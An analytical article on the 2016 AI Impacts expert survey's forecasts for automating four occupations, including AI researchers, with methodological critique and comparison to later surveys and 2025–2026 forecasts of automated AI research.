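# The 2016 expert survey's forecasts for automating truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers

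## How the 2016 survey asked about jobs and what it found

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks machine learning researchers when they expect machines to reach various levels of ability. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, first ran it in 2016 and repeated it with nearly the same questions in 2022 and 2023. The survey is best known for its forecast of when machines will outdo humans at everything, but a smaller set of questions in 2016 asked about four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Respondents expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in about a decade and an AI researcher's job around the end of the century. The forecast for AI research is of particular interest because machines that can do this work could speed up the development of better machines.

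### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who worked at Oxford and Yale. They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied, or 21%. Respondents were paid to fill in an online form, which took about 12 minutes, between May 3 and June 28, 2016. Some 82% of them worked in academia and 21% in industry, so a few did both.

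The respondents build learning algorithms, so they all knew AI research firsthand, but few of them are likely to have had the same knowledge of trucking, retail or surgery. This difference is relevant when comparing their forecasts for the four jobs.

The figure of 352 also overstates how many people made the job forecasts. To keep the form short, the survey gave each person a random selection of its questions. Most respondents got a direct question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A minority got the questions about occupations instead. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count 97 responses to the 2016 occupation questions and 259 to the HLMI question, before any removal of invalid answers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a paper on the 2023 round of the survey.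 Press coverage tended to miss this. For instance, InsideHook's *Machines Will Take Your Job in _____ Years* (2017) credited the forecasts to 352 leaders in AI research, more than three times the actual number.

### What the occupation questions said

According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the questions about jobs began by defining an occupation as *fully automatable* once machines can do it without human help, both better and at lower cost than people can. This is a demanding standard. A robot arm controlled by a surgeon doesn't meet it, because the machine has human help. Neither does a truck that drives itself well but costs more to run than a truck with a driver.

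The definition came with instructions to ignore any part of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." The forecast dates therefore don't account for regulation, union contracts or customers' tastes. The forecast for retail salespeople could come true while shops still employed as many of them as ever, so the forecasts are hard to check against employment figures.

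The form then listed the four jobs as "present-day occupations", in the order truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher. That phrase defines each job by what it involved in 2016. This hardly matters for truck driving, but AI researchers' work has changed a good deal since then, and a machine that can do everything a 2016 researcher did might still be unable to do the later version of the job.

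Next, each respondent named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and gave a forecast for it. The final question asked when *full automation of labor* would occur, meaning that every occupation is fully automatable. The aggregate forecast was 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI. The questions always came in the same order. Grace (2017) points out in *Some survey results!* that everyone who got this block therefore thought about the four jobs first, then about a very hard job of their own choosing, and only then about all jobs together.

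The survey's third kind of question covered 32 *milestone tasks*, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems. The bar was lower for these than for occupations, since a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, regardless of running cost. Grace warns against reading the tasks and the occupations on one scale, because an occupation should always come later than a narrow task with a similar name. The published chart puts "math research" decades earlier than "AI researcher", but this doesn't show that respondents thought mathematics was easier, because the first item is a task (proving theorems) and the second is a whole job.

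### Two ways of asking for a date

The survey put its timing questions in one of two forms and split respondents evenly between them. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, the form supplied the probabilities and asked for the dates: how many years until a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that the job is fully automatable? In the *fixed-years framing*, the form supplied the dates and asked for the probabilities: how likely is it within 10, 20 and 50 years? (The appendix to the published paper gives the middle period as 25 years, but the form that respondents saw had 20.)

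A person's beliefs about when something will happen can be drawn as a rising curve that shows the probability that it has happened by each year. Both framings asked for points on this curve. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents were given three probabilities and estimated the year when the curve would reach each one, while in the fixed-years framing they were given three years and estimated the probability for each. Because respondents were randomly assigned to a framing, the two groups should have described much the same curves.

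They did not. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers, meaning the middle response to each question, taken directly from what people wrote:

| Occupation | Years to 10% chance | Years to 50% chance | Years to 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
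| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The framing makes little difference for truck driving. Both groups put the even chance of automation at 10 years, though one group gave a 90% chance by 20 years and the other gave 75%. For surgery, one group put the even chance at 30 years and the other at 50. The answers for AI research differ much more. People asked for dates put the even chance at 50 years, while people asked for probabilities gave only a 10% chance by then.

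The fixed-years group's answers for AI research did not reach a 50% chance, so they give no date to compare with the 50 years. For a rough estimate, a smooth curve of the type the researchers used (described below) that passes through 1% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years reaches 50% at about 120 years. This extrapolates far beyond the answers given, and the medians need not come from any one person. Still, it suggests that the change of wording moved the date for AI researchers by roughly 70 years, though it did not move the date for truck drivers.

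Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in all their forecasting questions and in pilot studies, and other researchers had documented it earlier. Nobody knows which framing gives more accurate forecasts. Part of the effect may arise because the fixed-years form lets respondents avoid forecasting beyond 50 years. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do AI research can simply enter 0, 1 and 10 percent, whereas the fixed-probabilities form asks for a year by which it will very probably have happened. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the table, where the gap is widest for the job that respondents considered hardest to automate.

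The order of the four jobs is the same in both framings and is fairly solid. AI research comes last by a wide margin, though respondents could think of jobs that would take longer to automate. For the occupation they wrote in themselves, the median forecast for an even chance of automation was 100 years, twice as long as for AI research. Slate Star Codex (2017), the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, raised the possibility that researchers rank their own work as harder to automate because they may see every difficult part of it and picture other people's jobs as a few simple steps. The survey cannot test this because it asked no truck drivers or surgeons.

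### From individual answers to a single date

The dates that newspapers quoted come from an *aggregate forecast* and are not in the table above. This forecast combines everyone's answers, from both framings, into one curve. Grace and colleagues made it in three steps.

The researchers first turned each person's three answers into a full curve. They used gamma curves, which start at zero and rise toward 100%, with one adjustable number for the shape and another for the scale. For each respondent, they chose the curve with the smallest sum of squared differences from the three probabilities. With only two adjustable numbers, a curve usually can't match all three answers exactly. For example, the median answers for AI research were a 10% chance within 25 years, 50% within 50 and 90% within 100. For someone who gave those answers, a gamma curve that matches the 50% point and comes close to the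 10% point reaches 90% at about 91 years instead of 100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found some worse misfits, in which the curve matched two points but was far from the third, always the 10% or the 90% point. Adamczewski then tried curves that pass through all three points exactly, and the aggregate forecast barely changed.

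Second, they averaged the curves. For each year, they read from each person's curve the probability that the event would have happened by then, and took the mean. These means form a new curve for the group.

Third, they read off the year in which the group's curve crosses 50%. That is the published date.

This procedure can give a date quite different from the middle answer. For example, three respondents might give 50% dates for some job that are 50, 90 and 400 years away. Using an exponential curve for each, which is a gamma curve of shape 1, keeps the arithmetic short. With this curve, a respondent whose 50% date is *m* years away assigns a probability of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*) to the event happening within *t* years.

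The middle answer is 90 years, but at 90 years the three people assign probabilities of 71%, 50% and 14%, which average only 45%. The aggregate date is about 107 years, when the probabilities are 77%, 56% and 17% and their average reaches 50%. It is later than the middle answer because the third respondent is so doubtful that the other two have to be fairly confident before the average reaches 50%.

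The method usefully limits how much one extreme answer can distort the result. If the doubter had said 4,000 years instead of 400, the aggregate date would have moved from 107 years to about 132, while a plain average of the three dates would have jumped from 180 years to 1,380. Some respondents do give enormous numbers, so an average of the dates would be useless.

Other ways of combining the answers are defensible. Adamczewski compares the average curve with one built from the median probability in each year. In the 2023 data, the average curve gives higher probabilities than the median curve in the early years and lower ones in the later years for all four jobs. The average curve takes some account of everyone's view, including that of people who expect the event very soon and people who hardly expect it at all. The median curve gives a more confident forecast. Adamczewski prefers it,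 but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

Grace explains that the "median estimates" in the published chart are the dates at which the averaged curve reaches 50%. In the table above, "median" has its usual meaning, the middle answer among respondents.

### The published dates

Grace and colleagues state the aggregate 50% date in words for three of the jobs: 2027 for truck driver, 2031 for retail salesperson and 2053 for surgeon. These dates are 11, 15 and 37 years after 2016. Each is a little later than the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing (10, 13.5 and 30 years), as one would expect, because the aggregate also includes the later answers of the fixed-years group.

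The paper shows the date for AI researcher only as a circle on the timeline chart, so readers have to estimate the number from the axis. Slate Star Codex gave it as 80 years and InsideHook as 80 to 90, which would put the date between 2096 and 2106. A more exact date deserves some suspicion unless it was calculated from the raw data.

The median respondent who had to supply dates said 50 years, but the aggregate is 80 or more. Most of that gap probably comes from pooling the two framings. One gamma curve roughly fits 25, 50 and 100 years, and another fits the fixed-years answers and crosses 50% at about 120 years. The average of the two curves crosses 50% at about 73 years. Doubters with very late dates, like the third person in the worked example, could account for the rest. "Researchers expect the automation of AI research in 80-odd years" describes a compromise between two groups who gave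 very different answers, not a typical respondent in either group.

### Differences by region

The survey's most striking division was geographical. Grace and colleagues sorted respondents by where they had taken their undergraduate degree, as a stand-in for country of origin, and found that those from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. For the four jobs the aggregate 50% dates, in years from 2016, were:

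| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |

(Readers who look up the first public version of the paper will find different labels. There, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, attached the surgeon's dates to truck drivers, the truck driver's to retail and the retail salesperson's to surgeons. The later version corrects this. The AI researcher row is the same in both.)

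Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates than respondents from North America for every job, but the difference was much smaller than for HLMI. It was under half a year for truck driving and about 15 years for AI research. Europeans gave the latest dates for truck driving and surgery but the earliest for AI research, by almost 30 years.

These regional figures are too weak a basis for a theory. If the 97 people who got the occupation questions had the same mix of origins as respondents in general, each column rests on 25 to 30 people, and about half of them answered in each framing. The framing effect for AI research is so large that a few more fixed-years forms in one region than in another could shift that region's date by decades. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. In the bottom row, all three regional dates are at least 80 years and two are above 100, so if the overall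 date really is 80 to 90 years, respondents from the rest of the world probably gave much earlier dates.

### Who did not reply

Four in five of the researchers contacted did not take part, which raises the worry that people with strong views on AI were keener to answer. The organisers tried to head this off by leaving the subject of the survey out of the invitation. Afterwards they collected public information, such as citation counts and career length, on 406 respondents and on a random sample of 399 people who had not replied. (They do not explain why this count of respondents is higher than 352.)

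Researchers who did not respond had more citations on average than those who did (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). Women made up 10% of non-respondents and 5.4% of respondents. All three differences are statistically significant, though Grace and colleagues call them small. The shares from Asia, Europe and North America differed by three or four percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

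These differences would distort the forecasts only if the traits involved were related to what people forecast, which the organisers could check for HLMI. Citations, seniority and gender had no detectable relation to the date a person gave. Region had a strong one, but it was also the trait on which respondents and non-respondents were most alike. The organisers therefore rule out a large bias from the traits they measured, though unmeasured traits, such as an interest in the future of AI, could still have caused one.

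The check also covers only the HLMI question. The organisers published no such analysis for the four jobs. It would have been most useful for AI research, because someone with 20 years in the field may well have a different idea from a doctoral student of what the job consists of, and too few people with that much experience responded.

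## Why the automation of all jobs was forecast later than human-level AI

The aggregate forecast was 122 years for full automation of labor and 45 years for HLMI. Both questions ask when machines will be better and cheaper than people at everything, so the dates should be close, and if they differ, HLMI should come later.

A late date for full automation is not odd in itself, because labor can't be fully automated until the slowest occupation can be. Anyone who expects AI research to take 50 years to automate must expect full automation to take at least that long, and quite possibly longer, since some other job could come later still.

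HLMI is at least as demanding as automating all jobs. A job is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The reverse may not be true, because some tasks may not be part of any job. AI Impacts therefore reasons that, logically, AI research must become automatable no later than all labor, and all labor no later than HLMI.

### How the answers break the order

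The median answers were:

| | HLMI | AI researcher | Full automation of labor | Write-in "final" occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years to 10% chance | 15 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Years to 50% chance | 40 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| Years to 90% chance | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Chance within 50 years | 30% (within 40 years) | 10% | 3% | 3.5% |

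(The HLMI figure in the last row differs because a typo made that question ask about 40 years instead of 50.)

Respondents who gave dates put HLMI ten years before the automation of AI research and 50 years before full automation. Respondents who gave probabilities rated HLMI a thousand times more likely than full automation within 20 years. The aggregate forecasts also put HLMI earlier, with a 10% chance after 9 years, compared with 20 years for full automation.

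The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of full automation within 20 years, but the median answer for the same period was 0.01%. The aggregate averages everyone's probabilities, so a minority who think full automation fairly likely can lift it far above the median. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that most respondents' curves showed a very low probability of full automation by 2040 and 2060, while a few showed a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. If opinion in 2016 was similarly split, few respondents held a view close to the aggregate.

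Taken at face value, the two aggregate forecasts imply a period of about 75 years in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people but still can't do every job. Peter (2017) pointed this out in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, and called the results bizarre. Quite possibly no respondent believed there would be such a gap. The survey asked each person about either HLMI or full automation, so the contradiction is between the two groups' answers.

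Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the groups should have held a similar mix of opinions, even though about 259 people answered on HLMI and only 97 on full automation. Chance differences between the groups could move a date by some years, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. The trait most closely tied to HLMI forecasts was the region where respondents had studied. Grace and colleagues report that those who studied in Asia forecast HLMI in 30 years and full automation in 104.2, while those who studied in North America forecast them in 74 and 168.6 years. Even if only the North American group had answered about HLMI and only the Asian group about full automation, the forecast for full automation would still have been 30 years later. The gap also reappeared in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so something about the questions must account for most of it.

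The organisers suspected that any single wording would introduce a bias they couldn't detect, so they asked about human-level AI directly, through occupations, and by extrapolation from progress in each respondent's own subfield.

### The different figures for full automation

The 2018 paper gives the aggregate forecast for full automation as 122 years in the body and 120 in the abstract. Rounding down by two years does little to make the result less weird, which counts against Peter's suspicion that the organisers were playing it down. Counted from 2016, the two figures give 2138 and 2136. The 2025 journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2023 survey has both, with 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. The later year is better to quote because it comes from the unrounded figure.

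AI Impacts gives a median of 90 years for an even chance of full automation, while the appendix to the 2018 paper gives 100. The appendix lists 50, 100 and 200 years for the three probabilities, the same figures that AI Impacts lists for the write-in occupation. Someone may have copied the wrong row, or the two analyses may have excluded different answers. Both medians are far later than the 40 years for HLMI.

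### Two inversions among the job forecasts

The same people answered all the occupation questions, one after another, and even their forecasts are out of order in two places.

The write-in occupation had a median of 100 years, against 90 for all occupations together. Full automation includes the write-in job, so a person who gives that job 100 years should give full automation at least 100. If every respondent did this, the median for full automation could not fall below the median for the write-in job. Either some people contradicted themselves within two consecutive questions, or some answered only one of them, so that the medians describe slightly different groups. A few such people could have been enough, because about half of the 97 supplied dates and people tend to choose round numbers for forecasts this distant. With an even number of answers, a median of 90 could be the midpoint between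 80 and 100. If the correct median for full automation is the paper's figure of 100, the two medians are consistent.

The other is in the regional figures, where the aggregate forecast from respondents in Asia was 109.0 years for AI researcher and 104.2 for full automation. Europe (80.0 and 130.8) and North America (123.6 and 168.6) have the expected order. Contradictory or missing answers could be responsible here too. In the 2023 survey, people skipped the question asking for AI researcher dates more often than any other question, and 90.3% of those who saw it answered it.

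The curve fitting could also have produced this inversion from sensible answers. The median answers of the people who supplied probabilities gave the automation of AI research a 1% chance within 20 years and 10% within 50, and gave full automation lower chances, 0.01% and 3%. A gamma curve through the two points for AI research reaches 50% at about 120 years. The curve for full automation has to be steeper, because the probability grows 300-fold between 20 and 50 years instead of tenfold, and it reaches 50% at about 105 years. The two curves cross a little before year 90. After that, full automation is more likely than the automation of AI research, which none of these answers implied. The Asian dates fall in this range, half a century beyond the last year that the fixed-years form asked about.

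If everyone had answered coherently and the curves had matched their beliefs exactly, the chance each person gave to full automation by any given year would be no higher than the chance they gave to automating AI research or the write-in job. Averages and medians preserve that order, so neither inversion could have occurred.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents forecast full automation so much later than HLMI. The 2024 preprint of their paper on the 2023 survey lists several possible explanations, and the 2016 answers count against some more than others.

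The question about full automation followed questions about specific jobs, whereas the HLMI question came near the start of the form, without them. Concrete cases may bring to mind obstacles that the words "every task" do not. If so, people would give much earlier dates for full automation without the job questions, and later dates for HLMI after them. The organisers never varied the order, so the survey provides no direct test of this. The milestone tasks offer weak evidence for it. HLMI includes proving theorems, yet people who supplied dates for proving publishable theorems gave a median of 50 years, ten years later than for HLMI. But only 31 people got the theorem question, across both framings. Even if the explanation is right, it is unclear which date to trust, because the examples might have corrected an oversight or made everything look hard.

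Respondents may also have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. If so, saying plainly in the HLMI question that physical tasks count should shrink the gap, and desk jobs should get dates no later than HLMI. But AI research is mostly a desk job, and its median date was later than HLMI's. Truck driving and retail work, which involve moving things around, had the earliest dates of the four occupations. The write-in answers from 2023 also count against this explanation, since the largest group was computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Robotics may explain part of the gap, but respondents seem to have thought mainly of intellectual work as the last to be automated.

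A third possibility is that people forecast when machines would actually replace workers, despite being told to think about feasibility. Their forecasts would then be late wherever regulation or custom slows adoption, and the 10-year forecast for truck driving does not look like that. People might still have forgotten the instruction by the end of the block, since "full automation of labor" sounds like an event in the economy. Peter considered this explanation and decided it was wishful thinking. One of his reasons was that the HLMI definition specifies "unaided" machines, which should have made the HLMI date later, not earlier. But he was using the 2018 paper's shortened definition of full automation. The full definition also specifies unaided machines, so this objection fails.

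The HLMI question also included an assumption that the occupation questions lacked. According to AI Impacts, respondents in 2023 were told to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption." Someone who expects a war or other catastrophe to halt research could therefore consistently give a later date for full automation. But expected disruption can explain at most a small part of the gap. Suppose HLMI and full automation are the same event, with a 10% chance of happening within 20 years if science continues undisturbed. For the overall chance to be as low as the 0.01% respondents gave, they would have to be at least 99.9% sure of a major disruption in that time. Yet the same respondents gave truck driving a 75% chance of being automated within those 20 years. The arithmetic is rough because these figures are medians.

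Peter preferred a less flattering explanation, that researchers shape their answers to their audience. In his view, they want funders to believe that AI's problems can be solved within a career, and voters to believe that mass unemployment will wait until today's workers have retired. This would lead them to give early dates for technical achievements and late dates for jobs. But respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople within about 15 years, which would not reassure many voters. The survey was also confidential. Peter admitted that his explanation still left the size of the effect strange.

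Finally, the two questions may concern different events. Grace and colleagues concede that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. If a task is something short and well specified, machines might be able to do every task long before they could do a whole job, which also involves working out what needs doing. HLMI should then fall close to the hardest milestone tasks and well before the hardest jobs. The aggregate forecasts fit this pattern. The latest of the 32 tasks, proving publishable theorems, was at 43.4 years and HLMI at 45, while AI researcher was at 80 or more and full automation at 122. But the same pattern would appear if thinking about specific jobs had led respondents to give later dates for all the occupation questions.

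The 2025 version of the paper no longer mentions physical work or adoption. It keeps, as possible explanations, the order of the questions, the assumption about science, and the possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected. A survey could test these separately by changing one feature at a time, for instance by asking some people about full automation without first asking them about particular jobs.

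Works that quote a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the date for HLMI or the date for full automation. Among 20 works that cite the 2024 preprint, Adamczewski found six that gave only the HLMI date, one that gave both dates and 13 that gave neither. Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the questions as two framings of one question and pool the answers with equal weight. This prevents people from choosing the date they like, but if respondents had different events in mind for the two questions, the pooled date is not a forecast of either event.

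### "Math research" and "AI researcher"

The chart in the 2018 paper shows "math research" at 43.4 years and "AI researcher" at about 88, by Peter's reading of the axis. AI Impacts warns that the first is only a task, so the dates don't show which field respondents thought was harder to automate. If the survey had asked about a mathematician's whole job, which also includes supervising students and judging other people's work, the date should have been later. AI Impacts adds that nobody knows whether people treat questions about narrow tasks more like the HLMI question or more like the occupation questions.

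The unprocessed answers are another reason for caution. People who supplied dates gave a median of 50 years to an even chance for both the theorems and the AI researcher's job. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance within 50 years was 40% for the theorems and 10% for the job, so most of the 45-year gap on the chart probably comes from their answers.

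## Later surveys and forecasts of when AI research will be automated

The forecast for AI researchers gets more attention than the other three because AI that does AI research could speed up its own development. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* lists people who have considered this possibility, including Alan Turing in 1951.

### Whether progress would feed on itself

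The survey described this argument to some respondents and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. In the version they read, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technology improves faster, AI included, and in under five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 answers leaned toward doubt, though. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 47% of the 299 people who answered thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right and 29% thought it likely or quite likely, so the median only just falls in the middle group. (The chart in the 2025 journal paper pairs "quite likely" with 0–20% and "quite unlikely" with 81–100%, which is backwards.)

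Other respondents answered one of two related questions, assuming in both that HLMI exists. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. Grace and colleagues report the same figures for 2016, except that the 60% was 50%.

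These answers don't show when the feedback would begin. Someone who accepts the argument but expects people to go on doing AI research until 2100 has little reason to expect an explosion soon. However, the feedback could begin before the job is fully automatable, because the argument only requires machines to do nearly all of the work.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. The aggregate forecasts for machines that can do everything were:

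| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on full automation | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. The obvious explanation for the larger shift is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The date for full automation moved later in 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. The 2022 change may be partly noise, since it is based on only 97 and 202 answers, but the 2023 change is harder to dismiss.

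The 2023 survey invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but this apparently did not cause the change. Respondents from the new and original venues differed by about six years on full automation and by less than half a year on AI researchers. The framing effect does not explain the change either. In 2023, respondents who supplied dates gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, and those who supplied probabilities gave it an even chance within 34 years. Both figures are shorter than the 37 years that the two groups together gave in 2022.

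Respondents gave earlier dates for all four jobs in 2023 than in 2022, with the largest change for AI research. Grace and colleagues compared the average answers of people who gave dates, leaving out the most extreme answers. The expected time until an even chance of automation fell by about 22 years for AI researchers, six for surgeons and three and a half for retail salespeople, and hardly changed for truck drivers. The margin of error on the 22 years is wide, from about 9 to 35.

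Of the four jobs, only AI researcher has an earlier date than in 2016. Respondents in both later surveys gave later dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons. Grace and colleagues show the new dates only on charts, but some can be narrowed down. The 2023 chart appears to list its items in order of date, and truck driver comes between two tasks that the preprint puts at 12 years, which makes its date about 2035. The 2016 respondents had put truck driving 11 years away, in 2027.

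Retail salesperson comes before truck driver on the same chart, the reverse of their order in 2016, and its date must fall between 2031, the 2016 forecast, and about 2035. The date for surgeon must be later than the 2016 forecast of 2053. The date for AI researcher is later than surgeon's but earlier than the 2016 forecast of around 2100, which leaves a range of several decades.

Many respondents still thought that work like their own would be among the last to be automated. When they wrote in a job themselves, they most often chose computer and mathematical occupations, while management came fourth with 49 answers and arts and media fifth with 39. They had just answered a question about AI researchers, which may have led them to think of computing. Their forecast dates for these write-in jobs also moved earlier, by about 32 years on the same trimmed average.

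Grace ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods described the results as "coming soon", but by May 2026 AI Impacts' blog listed no posts newer than the FAQ. People writing about AI timelines in 2026 therefore still relied on answers from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, treats the 2023 survey as the most recent large one and contrasts its HLMI date of 2047 with prediction markets and computing-based models, whose central estimates are in the 2030s. It also mistakenly describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to ignore adoption.

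### Research tasks and the research job

The 2023 survey added several tasks that are much closer to AI research than most of those in 2016. In the easiest, a machine gets a one-sentence instruction and has to download an open-source language model and train it further to do better on a chosen test. Respondents gave this at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. A harder task was to replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference without human help. Grace and colleagues report an even chance of this within 12 years, or by 2035. The hardest was to take a research question, carry out a study to help answer it and write a paper good enough for such a conference. Respondents gave that an even chance within 19 years, or by 2042.

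So they expected a gap of at least a decade between a machine that can write a publishable paper and one that can replace an AI researcher. This is surely partly because a person supplies the question in the paper-writing task, while a researcher also has to decide which questions deserve a year's effort and when to give up on one. Cost also plays a part, since a system that spent a million dollars on each acceptable paper would pass the task but wouldn't replace a researcher who costs less.

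The size of the gap is still suspect, because respondents gave later dates for occupations in general. They put HLMI in 2047, only five years after their date for the machine-written paper and earlier than their dates for automating surgeons or AI researchers.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts come from smaller groups and from individuals, and their definitions of automation differ. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They questioned eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have very good records on questions of all kinds. They asked about the acceleration that might result from automating AI research, not when it would be automated.

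METR measured progress by *effective compute*. Effective compute grows 100-fold when a new model is as good as an old method would be with 100 times the computing power, whether the gain comes from more chips or better algorithms. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The AI experts gave a median of 20% and the superforecasters 8%.

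METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' estimate barely changed, to 20.5%. When asked to suppose instead that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So even if these 18 people knew when AI research would be automated, they would not know when to expect rapid progress. METR describes the results as only suggestive. METR itself read the trends as showing that, in under a decade, AI might match people on research projects that take months.

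A much larger group answered a broader question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such a system can cost up to five times as much as the professional. AI research is mainly non-physical, so AGI could do most of it, but a machine five times as expensive as a researcher would not meet the ESPAI definition.

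The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, a rough calculation from the experts' medians puts their date for a 50% chance of AGI in the late 2050s. The question also covers every office job, so someone could answer 2050 and still expect machines to take over AI research much sooner.

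There is some evidence that the panel's forecasts lagged behind AI progress. The panel also forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human expert time, that the best AI model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

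People who work at AI companies expect faster change. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the Anthropic staff who responded think AI will be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expect the same for their own jobs. The Anthropic staff are not all researchers, and the remaining 20% of their work could be the hardest to automate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support developing ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but gave no date. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, whose plans for the company include building automated researchers. Employees of AI companies know the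 most about unreleased systems, but they also chose to work at companies that are betting on rapid progress.

The earliest dates come from a few individuals. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In Patel's interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate the research process in 2027.

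The AI Futures Project also forecasts a less demanding milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could write all the code for an experiment but still need a person to think of the experiment, so its arrival would not mean that AI research was automated.

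Erdil, who argues for longer timelines in the 2026 debate, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. If full automation means all jobs, that median is 76 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date and would have been among the most optimistic forecasts in the survey.

### Reasons for early and late dates

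Patel's main reason for the change of mind was mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought it would be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, longer than for any of the other 38 tasks. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The forecast was about 24 years too late, which is a good reason to distrust the survey's dates for machine learning papers.

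The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI systems are automating mathematical proof but have shown little sign of producing deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, and a proof is often valuable mainly because it leads to them. An AI company mostly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. If so, a machine that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could be very useful to the company.

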